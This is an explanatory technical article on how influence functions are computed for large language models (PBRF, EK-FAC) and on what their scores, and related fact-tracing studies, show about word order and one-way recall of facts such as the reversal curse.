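# Influence-function evidence on word order and one-way recall of facts in language models

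## Two explanations for one-way recall of facts

Large language models often learn a fact from their training text in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Cruise when asked who her son was. Researchers have offered two explanations for failures like this. One is that the training text mostly mentions the famous son before the obscure mother. The other is that the model may store a fact as a one-way lookup, in this case from his name to hers. Influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how much a single piece of training text contributes to a given output, can provide evidence about both.

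### Next-token training and the reversal curse

A GPT-style model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, the model processes a very large body of text, called the corpus. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Each adjustment is called a training step.

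When a model trains on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the training step raises the probability of "Mary" after a context that includes the son's name. The model also has to predict "Tom Cruise", but only from the text before the sentence, because the mother's name comes later. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states more generally that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A but does not directly reinforce predicting A from B.

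Researchers test what a model has learned by giving it a prompt and measuring the probability it assigns to a completion. For example, the prompt might be "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". The prompt and completion together are called a query. Only the completion's tokens count towards the measured probability.

A next-token model shows the reversal curse if training on "A is B" does not make it more likely to produce A when given B. A wrong answer is not enough to show this, because the model might still rank the right name well above other names without putting it first. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name, and their definition requires that the correct name be no more likely.

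The reversal curse arises when a model has to recall a fact from its weights. If the prompt itself contains the sentence about Tom Cruise's mother, the model can easily work out whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, so the curse does not come from an inability to reason about the relation.

### What an influence score measures

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found that adding a training sequence noticeably raises the probability of a completion only when phrases related to the prompt come before phrases related to the completion. When they reversed the order of these phrases but kept the content, the estimated effect fell sharply, sometimes to almost nothing.

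A training sequence is a passage of text, 512 tokens long in the study. The prompt-related phrase comes first in a same-order sequence and second in a flipped-order sequence. The order is relative to the query, so a sentence that begins with George Washington and then calls him the first president is a flipped-order sequence for the query above, but a same-order sequence for a query that starts with his name.

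An influence score estimates how much the log-probability of a completion would change if one copy of a training sequence were added to the training set. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, which summarizes the company's study for general readers, describes this as a counterfactual about how the added copy would change the trained weights, and so the outputs. Retraining a large model once per example would take far too much computation, so the score approximates the result. It covers only small changes around the model's final weights.

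Scores are in units of natural log-probability, so a sequence with a score of 1 would multiply a completion's probability by e (about 2.72), raising it from 2% to about 5.4%, for example. A score of 0.1 raises the probability by roughly a tenth of its current value, a score of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a score of −0.1 lowers it by roughly a tenth. Each score covers the whole completion, so "George Washington" gets one score however many tokens it contains.

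Real scores are small. Grosse and colleagues report that values above 0.1 are rare, and none of the eight queries whose scores they plotted had a sequence above 1. A completion with a probability of one in a million sits about 13.8 units below certainty, so at 0.1 per sequence, and assuming that the effects simply add up, it would take well over a hundred sequences to make up that difference. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the completions they examined drew on many training sequences rather than on one or a handful. The number of sequences in each order therefore matters, as well as how much each one contributes.

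### Corpus order and one-way lookup

According to the corpus-direction explanation, a model recalls a fact better in one direction because its training text states the fact mostly in that order. Berglund and colleagues proposed this for the celebrity facts, suggesting that the text probably contains fewer passages that name the parent before the child. They could not check this because GPT-4's training set is not public.

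Such imbalances are to be expected. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) points out that frequently mentioned entities tend to appear as the subject of a sentence more than as the object, and that subjects usually come first in declarative sentences. A fact linking a famous person to an obscure one will therefore tend to start with the famous person. For example, people who mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer are mostly writing about Tom Cruise, so they will tend to name him first.

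The directional-recall explanation holds that a trained model retrieves a fact by a one-way lookup from A to B, and that getting from B to A needs a separate entry. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output), set it out in a thread in September 2023. To answer a question about A, the model has to recognise A among all possible inputs and connect it to producing B. In Nanda's account, the model uses different weights to recognise "Tom Cruise" than to produce "Tom Cruise", so a training step that strengthens the path from A to B sends no signal to the weights needed to get from B to A.

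A printed telephone directory works in a similar way. It is sorted by name, so anyone can use it to find a number from a name. It also in some sense contains the information needed to find a name from a number, but doing so is impractical without a second directory sorted by number.

The two explanations are compatible, and some writers have held both. The 2023 blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* gives the directional-recall explanation, treating recall as a lookup that depends on context. It also points to the corpus, where the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" appears so rarely that there is no reason for a model to use capacity on learning what follows from it.

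### Text, training step and computation

Much of the confusion goes away once one separates three levels at which a fact can be lopsided.

At the lowest level, the text, anyone with access to the corpus can in principle count the passages with A before B and those with B before A. The corpus-direction explanation is mainly a claim about these counts.

The second possible explanation is that learning is order-specific. Training on a passage with A before B would then improve the model's prediction of B from A but hardly change its prediction of A from B. An influence score is evidence about this explanation because it estimates how adding one sequence to the training data would change one prediction, whatever else is in the corpus.

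The last level is what the trained model computes from a prompt. It may use a one-way lookup, or it may use a shared record of the fact that serves both directions. The directional-recall explanation is a claim about this computation, though Nanda's version also gives a reason why a training step should be order-specific.

Order-specific learning doesn't quite follow from how next-token training works. Berglund and colleagues note that people often vary the order in which they state things, so a corpus that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A". A good enough learner could use that regularity to raise its estimate of the second sentence's probability after seeing the first. They also say that their sketch of why ordinary training steps are short-sighted does not rule out a model that stores A and B symmetrically. Nanda is more doubtful and says he can't see a reasonable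 way for a model to implement the symmetry. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether training steps are order-specific.

An example with invented numbers shows how the levels combine. Suppose a corpus has 100 passages about a mother and her son, and 90 of them name the son first. Suppose also that each passage in the same order as a query adds 0.1 to the natural log of the right answer's probability, and that passages in the flipped order have no effect. For the query from son to mother, the total is 9, which multiplies the probability of the right answer by about 8,100. For the query from mother to son, the total is 1, which multiplies it by about 2.7.

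If flipped-order sequences were also worth 0.1, each query would collect 10 units despite the 90-to-10 split in the corpus. If they were still worth nothing but the corpus were split 50-50, each query would collect 5 units. Recall would be even in both cases. Corpus order therefore matters only if learning is order-specific, and one-way lookup produces a lopsided model only if the corpus is lopsided. So evidence for one explanation does not count against the other, and showing that learning is order-specific establishes a premise that both need.

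### What each explanation predicts

Three changes to the training set-up look, at first sight, like ways to tell the explanations apart.

| Situation | Corpus-direction explanation | Directional-recall explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The corpus states a fact equally often in both orders | Recall works about equally well both ways | The same, through two separate entries |
| (b) The model learns a new fact in one order only | Recall works in that order only | The same, since only one entry exists |
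| (c) Training also predicts earlier words from later ones | The gap stays if word order alone matters, and closes if what counts is which words the model must predict | The gap closes, because training now builds the second entry |

In case (a), the two explanations agree almost completely. Recall may not be exactly equal in both directions, since a two-word name is easier to reproduce than a long description, but neither explanation is consistent with a large gap. In the forum discussion of Nanda's thread, one participant thought it obvious that equal amounts of both orders would work, and added that this avoids the question of why a model that has seen one order fails to infer the other.

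Case (b) addresses that puzzle. It calls for invented facts because the experimenter can seldom be sure that a real fact never appeared in the corpus in the other order. Both explanations predict one-way recall, but the corpus-direction explanation does so only by assuming that learning is order-specific. Without that assumption, seeing a fact in one order would be enough to learn it in both directions. Berglund and colleagues trained existing models further on made-up celebrities and found that the models failed to recall the facts in reverse. This result counts against a symmetric learner but is consistent with both explanations.

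Case (c) looks more promising. Masked language modelling, for example, hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. The text keeps its order, but the model is now also trained to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Taken literally, the corpus-direction explanation implies that the gap should persist, because the corpus has not changed. That reading seems uncharitable, though, because word order matters to a next-token model by determining which words are context and which are targets, and a defender of the explanation can fairly say that masking changes this. On this reading, the two explanations again make the same prediction.

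The two explanations still differ on how the model stores facts. Directional recall implies two separate entries for each fact, even in a model that answers perfectly both ways. The corpus-direction explanation doesn't specify how facts are stored. It is compatible with a single shared record, provided that training in one order leaves that record usable in only one direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined this question in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, using models trained by masking. Reverse recall improved, but the internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as expected if the model had learned the two directions as separate entries.

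## How influence scores are computed for a large language model

Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation on the trained model. The calculation uses several approximations, some of which could in principle make flipped-order text look less useful than it is.

### The response function

In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk about the Anthropic study, Grosse (2023) traces influence functions to 1970s statisticians who wanted to know whether single data points had an outsized effect on their results.

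Suppose that training finds the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ sequences. The loss of a sequence, $\mathcal{L}$, is minus the log-probability that the model assigns to it. Now add one more sequence, $z_m$, and let a number $\epsilon$ set how much it counts:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$$

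The response function gives the best weights for each value of $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the extra sequence has no effect, and at $\epsilon = 1/N$ it counts as much as any other sequence, which amounts to adding one copy. Tracing the curve would require retraining, so an influence function uses only the slope at $\epsilon = 0$ and assumes the curve stays straight as far as $1/N$. Removing a copy corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so its estimated effect has the same size and the opposite sign.

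A standard theorem gives the slope without any retraining. If $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, the influence of $z_m$ on it is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

and dividing by $N$ gives the estimated effect of one added copy.

The last factor in the formula is the gradient of the training sequence's loss. It has one number per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over the corpus curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements that would quickly raise the loss on other text and allows more movement where the loss is nearly flat. The first factor shows which changes to the weights would raise the completion's log-probability.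 A positive score means that the weight change caused by the training sequence raises the completion's log-probability.

A made-up model with two weights shows how the Hessian affects the score. Suppose the added sequence pushes both weights upwards with a force of 1, and the total loss over the corpus has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 4 along the second. The weights then move by 1/100 and 1/4. If the completion's log-probability rises by 2 per unit of the first weight and by 0.4 per unit of the second, the score is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Multiplying the two gradients without dividing by the curvature would give 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, and most of that total would come from the first weight, even though it moves much less than the second.

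### Why large networks need a different target

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights. This assumption fails for large networks for two reasons. First, they have so many weights that many settings fit the data equally well. The loss then has no curvature in some directions, so $H$ has no inverse. Second, developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. The loss can then curve downwards in some directions, and the formula moves the weights the wrong way along them.

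Juhan Bae and colleagues proposed a replacement in 2022, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and Grosse and colleagues adopted it. It starts from the weights that training actually produced, $\theta^s$, and looks for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

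Here $h(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's output on a training input, and $D$ measures how far it has moved from the old output. For a language model, $D$ compares the old and new probabilities for the next token. The middle term rewards fitting the added sequence, and the last term penalises large changes to the weights, with strength $\lambda$, called the damping. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the best solution leaves the weights unchanged, so it no longer matters whether training had finished.

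The slope of this new function has the same form as before, with $G + \lambda I$ in place of $H$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the curvature that the loss would have if the model's outputs depended on its weights in a straight line. It never curves downwards, and adding $\lambda$ in every direction guarantees an inverse. The score that Grosse and colleagues computed is therefore

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s)$$

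The influence computation estimates how the trained model would change if it were adjusted to fit one more sequence while keeping its other predictions almost unchanged. This is a narrower counterfactual than retraining the model from scratch.

### How EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable

$G$ has one row and one column for every weight. A single weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs contains 4 million weights, so its part of $G$ has 16 trillion entries. Earlier researchers avoided building $G$ by using LiSSA, an algorithm that approaches the answer through repeated small corrections. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer often requires thousands of them, and the process must be repeated for every query.

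EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead fits a compact approximation of $G$ once per model. It first treats different weight matrices as independent, which removes the entries of $G$ that link them. Within a weight matrix, the gradient from a single token is the product of two vectors, the incoming activations and the error signal at the output. The method assumes these are statistically independent. In the example above, this reduces the 16 trillion entries to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for the inputs and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix for the outputs, or 17 million entries.

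These two small matrices define 4 million directions in which the weights can move. The eigenvalue correction measures how much the gradients vary along each direction, which removes some of the error caused by assuming independence. Inverting the result then only requires adding the damping to each of the 4 million values and dividing by the sums. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average value.

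Text complicates the calculation because a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and neighbouring tokens are related. Grosse and colleagues fitted the two small matrices as if tokens were independent but used the full summed gradients for the correction. To save memory on their largest model, they also split each small matrix into two blocks. The same kind of split changed the scores only slightly on their smallest model.

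Once the stand-in has been computed, each query requires one multiplication by the inverse, and scoring each candidate sequence requires only its gradient and a dot product. Computing the candidates' gradients takes more compute than any other step, so the searches of real text covered only part of the corpus.

### The models and weights in the study

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four transformer language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters (weights). They drew the training sequences from the same distribution of text that the models had trained on. All four were pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had not been fine-tuned into chat assistants.

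The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention, which moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Grosse and colleagues computed scores for the MLP weights only, because MLPs contain most of a transformer's weights and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They held fixed the attention weights, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the normalisation weights, and accepted that the scores would probably miss some influence.

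### Splitting a score by layer and by token

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, a score is the sum of one contribution per layer. Grosse and colleagues averaged these contributions over 50 queries, with 500 influential sequences each, and found that influence was spread about evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, though individual queries differed. For simple factual completions and famous quotations, most of the influence came from the upper layers, while for mathematics and programming, more came from the middle layers.

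The training gradient is also a sum over token positions, so each layer's contribution splits further by token. Grosse and colleagues displayed the result as coloured highlighting over the training text. The brightest word may not be the one that taught the model the answer, because the update at any position depends on activations that carry information from earlier tokens and on error signals that carry information back from later ones. If attention gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may be highlighted brightly even though deleting it would hardly matter. The highlighting also falls one place early, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. In "President George Washington", the highlighted word is often "President".

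A better test is to work out what would happen if a token were absent. Grosse and colleagues did this separately for a token's role as context and its role as a prediction target. For a query asking what water is composed of, the top training sequence contained the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". The simple method highlighted "of", while erasing tokens identified "water" as the most important context and "hydrogen" as the most important target. One would expect this pattern if a sequence helps by having the model predict the completion's words after reading the prompt's.

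### Checks against the PBRF and famous quotations

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC by comparing its scores with the PBRF, which they found by minimising the objective directly. They first used small networks trained on standard regression and image datasets. For each of ten test examples, they measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the true values across 500 random training examples. They then ran a similar comparison with five queries on the 810-million-parameter language model, where they could only approximate the PBRF.

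EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when there were several queries. Both did clearly better than the plain product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature. Grosse recalled in his talk that the team first considered EK-FAC "a kind of naive baseline".

Accounting for curvature also changed which sequences ranked highest. Grosse and colleagues used the 810-million-parameter model to rank 100,000 training sequences for a query about how economists measure inflation. Of the top 50 sequences under EK-FAC, 36 contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 of the top 50 under plain gradient products, which ranked a glossary of used-car damage terms first.

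A further check used six queries built from famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. If the method works, the most influential training text for each query should contain the passage. It did for all six, and near-identical passages filled the top 100 results.

Retrieving a famous quotation shows that the method can find same-order text, but not that it would detect flipped-order text that also helped, because a famous quotation nearly always appears in its usual order. The numerical comparison is more relevant to word order, but it covers only the smallest of the four models and uses the PBRF as the correct answer. Grosse and colleagues say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures what happens in real training.

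### Do the scores predict what retraining would do?

Influence scores have generally been poor at predicting the effects of retraining neural networks. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) summarises a study by Basu and colleagues, which found that the scores did not correlate strongly with the results of actual retraining in small networks of various depths and widths.

To find the cause, Bae and colleagues split the discrepancy into five parts, three of which accounted for most of it, according to Rohit and Laird. First, retraining usually starts from new random weights, whereas influence functions start from the trained ones. Second, the damping holds the weights near their starting point. Third, when training had not finished, running it again shows the effect of extra training as well as that of the missing example. The other two parts, the straight-line approximation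 and errors in solving the equations, were orders of magnitude smaller.

Defenders of influence functions conclude that the scores are decent estimates of something more local than the effect of retraining. This is a fair answer to the objection that the arithmetic is wrong, but it is less satisfying to someone who wants to know what a model learns from its data, because a method can always do well against a target chosen to match it.

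In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turn this dispute into a general framework. An influence score depends on three choices: which behaviour to measure, what to change about the training example, and what training process follows the change. Two methods that choose differently can produce different rankings even if both are exact. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple image classifier whose best weights they could compute precisely. Ranking examples by the effect of one training step gave nearly the same result as ranking them by the effect of five. The classical influence formula, which assumes that the weights settle into a new optimum, gave a ranking almost uncorrelated with the one-step ranking.

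That finding matters for one-way recall because order-specific learning is a claim about training steps, and an influence score does not simulate a training step. This difference may well be harmless here, since the test involved images and a very simple model, but a low score for a flipped-order sequence is still indirect evidence about what a training step on that sequence would do.

Influence scores also depend on which behaviour is measured. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions after corrupting some of the answers and some of the explanations. When they scored examples by their effect on the answer alone, they found the corrupted answers well, with detection scores between 0.64 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When they used the explanation text instead, the detection scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. The word-order study looks sound on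 this point, because Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of the completion alone, which is close to what people mean by recalling a fact.

Influence functions have performed poorly in other tests on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, then checked whether influence functions traced harmful responses to the harmful examples. When these made up 8% of the data, the top-ranked example for the Llama 2 model was harmful at most 7.3% of the time, which is no better than picking at random. One method traced instructions for insider trading to a tip about recycling paper. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal representations of the examples, found a harmful one about 98% of the time.

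The 2024 paper attributes the poor results to approximation error, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that weights can change without changing behaviour. Its results apply only partly to the word-order study, because its tests used LiSSA, DataInf and plain gradient products, not EK-FAC. The tests also updated only a small set of added weights and judged success by which examples ought to matter rather than by retraining. Still, the recycling tip is hard to defend.

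In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. They then retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with the selected examples, 2.5% of the data, either deleted or doubled in weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in these examples had a much stronger effect than rewriting those in randomly chosen examples. EK-FAC had therefore found examples that mattered, but it could not reliably predict how removing them or increasing their weight would change the model. This is a serious problem for reading a single small score literally, but less serious for interpreting a large and repeated difference between two kinds of text.

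In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the case of factual recall. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained again without the sentences that supported particular facts. For the facts learned only when those sentences were included, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. Even with the best method, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and at most 26% did in the model trained on Wikipedia. Results were better for grammatical patterns, with up to 86% for one of them.

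In a closer look at the Wikipedia model, using K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC is based, 66% of the top sentences were misses that mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such sentences are far more common than sentences with both, and that models may really learn from them which answers are likely in general. They also rescaled their scores in a way that favours very short sentences. Even so, a sequence can clearly get a positive score for a fact just by containing the right name, so any test of word order has to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the relation.

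### Which errors could create a false order effect

In their controlled comparisons, Grosse and colleagues kept the query the same and changed only the order of phrases in the training text. The completion's gradient and the approximate curvature are identical for both versions, so they cannot explain a difference in influence scores. Only the training gradient differs.

An error that multiplies all the scores for a query by the same factor does not change the ratio between the scores for the two orders. Random error would favour the flipped version about as often as the original, so it could not produce the same gap across many pairs. Any score given for a name alone would be added to both versions, making the gap look smaller than it is. Unreliable token highlighting does not matter here because the order effect concerns the total score.

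The weights left out of the calculation are a more plausible source of error. Some language models use the same table of vectors to read a token and to predict it. In such a model, training on "George Washington was the first President" could change the vector for "Washington" in a way that later helps the model produce the name. A score based on MLP weights alone would miss this, along with any useful changes to the attention weights from training on flipped-order text.

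Treating layers as independent could have a similar effect. In the exact formula, a change in one layer can lead to a compensating change in another, but EK-FAC ignores these interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues suspect that a model mainly uses its lower layers to represent a name it has read and its upper layers to produce a name it is predicting. If so, transfer from one order to the other might depend on those interactions.

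The straight-line approximation also leaves out any learning that needs several sets of weights to change together over many steps. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to generalise across word orders this way without it being visible in the scores.

All three problems could make flipped-order text look useless when it is not, but none gives a reason to doubt that same-order text helps. The high scores are therefore firmer evidence than the low ones, which need support from experiments that use ordinary training. In his talk, Grosse cited Berglund and colleagues' experiments with made-up facts as such support.

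## Searches of real training text and recall of real facts

Grosse and colleagues first noticed the word-order effect in ordinary training text, before any tests with invented sentences. They searched for the sequences that most raised the probability of "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". The top results consistently contained a phrase much like the prompt before the name. For the larger models, this held even when the wording differed considerably from the query's. In his 2023 talk, Grosse said that the reverse order, as in "George Washington was the first president", never appeared among the top results.

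A translation query produced a similar pattern. Its prompt was a short English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, and its completion was the same paragraph in Mandarin. Most of the 100 most influential sequences put English text before its Mandarin translation. One of them was a bilingual article about a singer's career. Its subject is unrelated to the query, so its influence probably comes from training the model to translate. This suggests that the order pattern extends beyond the recall of single facts.

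### How the searches chose their candidates

Computing a gradient for every sequence in the corpus would take as much computation as training the model, so Grosse and colleagues used two shortcuts. For some searches, they kept only the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query under TF-IDF, a standard formula for comparing texts by their shared words that gives rare words more weight. For others, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. Each training gradient can be reused for any number of queries, so the team handled about 50 at a time, Grosse said.

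The filter helped the researchers decide how many sequences to scan. They estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would include ten as influential as the filter's top ten, and they scanned at least twice that many.

A word-overlap filter misses passages that resemble a query in meaning but not in wording, and Grosse called the approach unworkable for this reason. But the filter shouldn't favour either word order, because its formula ignores word position, so "George Washington was the first president" and "The first president was George Washington" get the same score. The unfiltered scan covers only a fraction of the corpus, but leaving out sequences at random wouldn't favour one order over the other.

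Grosse and colleagues may have left out some flipped-order passages when choosing which sequences to display. They normally skipped sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens. They treated these as spurious, though they say it remains unclear whether such scores are errors. A flipped-order passage that helps only by containing the right name could easily show the same pattern.

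### The base-rate problem

Grosse himself raised the objection that the description-first order may be more common in the training data. If nearly every passage about the first president puts the description before the name, nearly every top passage will too, even if order has no effect on learning.

If order made no difference to influence and 90% of the relevant passages put the description first, the probability that all of the top twenty would do so would be 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If only half of the relevant passages put the description first, the probability would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The same top twenty would therefore be weak evidence of an order effect in the first case and very strong evidence in the second.

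These figures are correct only if the passages are independent, which is doubtful for web text because sites copy one another. If the twenty passages came from only five original texts, the probabilities would rise to 0.59 and 0.03.

Long passages make this problem worse. A 512-token sequence about Washington may connect him with his office several times. If it does so three times, and each time is equally likely to put the name or the office first, seven in eight such sequences will contain at least one description-first statement. One of the three top sequences that Grosse and colleagues show for their smallest model compares James Buchanan with George Washington and then lists presidents, starting with Washington, so the name appears both before and after the description. Berglund and colleagues also note that a single document will often state a fact in both orders.

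Grosse and colleagues don't report a base rate for either search. They could easily have estimated one from the 10,000 sequences selected by the word-overlap filter, since the filter ignores order. For the translation query, the base rate is the share of the corpus's passages containing both English and Mandarin that start with the English, and "mostly" might be no more than that share. They instead addressed this problem by reversing the order within a sequence and scoring both versions, so the corpus's proportions don't affect the comparison.

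### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Counting which half of a fact comes first only makes sense for passages that contain both halves, and many influential passages don't. For the Washington query, one influential sequence that Grosse and colleagues show for their largest model is about Thanksgiving proclamations. It mentions "President George Washington" but not that he was the first president.

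Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built a benchmark called FTRACE to measure how well training data attribution finds the passages that state a fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia and chose facts that the model got right only after this training. A method scored well if it ranked a sentence stating the fact near the top.

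BM25, a word-overlap formula that does not use the model, scored 77.6 out of 100. The best combination of model-based methods scored 67.7, even though Akyürek and colleagues gave these methods a shortened list of candidates that always included the right sentences. With made-up facts, a gradient-based method scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7. Two features of the made-up facts favored the gradient-based method. The model could not have partly learned them beforehand, and partial learning would have left little gradient to detect. Each entity also had four names, which made word overlap a less reliable guide.

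In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the entire training set of an 8-billion-parameter model rather than only part of it. Their method, TrackStar, compared 5,415 factual queries with all 365 million passages. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, compared with 84.5% for BM25.

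TrackStar's passages nevertheless affected the model more than BM25's. Chang and colleagues tested this by taking one more training step on a retrieved passage and measuring the change in the right answer's probability. The average change was +2.11% for TrackStar's passages and +0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact produced a smaller change (+0.52%) than TrackStar's choices (+0.90%).

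Part of the reason is that text can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. About 62% of TrackStar's passages contained at least part of the answer. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model with little information about a person may rely on statistical associations, such as between names and nationalities.

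A passage that contains only the answer has no order, so the proportion of description-first passages in a top-ranked list depends on whether one counts such passages. Word order may also partly explain the low figure for fact-stating sentences, a possibility that Chang and colleagues did not examine. Their prompts go from the subject of a fact to its object, for example from Carleton College to the country where it is located, but some of the Wikipedia sentences presumably name the country first. If learning is order-specific, a training step on those sentences would have almost no effect, and including them would lower the average. Wikipedia usually names the subject first, so word order is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

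The effect of word order would not be hard to check. Both studies use T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state, and Akyürek and colleagues mention that it records where the subject and object appear in each sentence. But neither study sorts its results by which comes first, and no later attribution study seems to have done so for real text. FTRACE would be a poor test because it hides one half of the fact and lets the model read the words on both sides of the gap. TrackStar's one-step test would suit the question well because it uses an ordinary next-token model.

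### Famous children and obscure parents

The best-known evidence about real facts comes from asking models questions, not from tracing their training data. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Asked to name the child of each of those parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time. They asked each reversed question ten times and counted GPT-4 as correct if it gave the right answer at least once.

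The gap is wider than these percentages suggest, because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly from child to parent, and it failed to reverse two-thirds of them. Selecting for correct answers always lets in some lucky ones, and the reversed questions had no such advantage, but luck could hardly account for a gap of this size.

GPT-4's fine-tuning may also have made it reluctant to give information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore measured probabilities in Meta's Llama-1 models, which had not been through that kind of fine-tuning, and found that these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Another problem is that a reversed question may have more than one correct answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that a reversed query is a valid test only if the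 original fact supports it. A celebrity has one mother, but she may have several children, so a model could correctly name a sibling and still be marked wrong.

The hardest problem to avoid is that reversing the question also replaces a famous name with an obscure one as the cue. If the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rarely appears in a model's training text, it may be useless as a cue, whatever order the two names appeared in. Nobody outside OpenAI could separate this effect from the effect of order, and Berglund and colleagues say the experiment is not a direct test of the reversal curse.

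*Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) shows that the better direction depends on who is famous. Four language models had to pick the right name from lists of 64, with each candidate scored using a sentence that ran either from child to parent or from parent to child. The child-to-parent sentence was more accurate by an average of 11.8 percentage points on the main set of facts, but the parent-to-child sentence was more accurate by 6.9 points on facts with a notable parent. This fits the corpus-direction explanation, but it would also fit if models were just better at using famous names as cues.

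### Counts from open corpora

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count how often it states a fact in each order. Much of the work with such text uses OLMo, a family of open models. Researchers have counted many other things in OLMo's training data, but apparently not how often it states facts in each order.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* counted how often entities appear in Dolma, the corpus used to train the OLMo models it studied. The models recognised a fact more readily when it had a common subject and a rare object than when it was inverted to have a rare subject and a common object. This asymmetry was strongly correlated with the difference in frequency, and models from the Llama and Qwen families showed it too. However, the frequency of a name is at best a rough guide to where it appears in a sentence.

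Other studies have counted how often names appear together. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often the corpus mentions each fact and found that this strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it, even early in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often entities and pairs of entities had appeared in the training data by each saved version of OLMo 2. Such pair counts are the same whichever name comes first.

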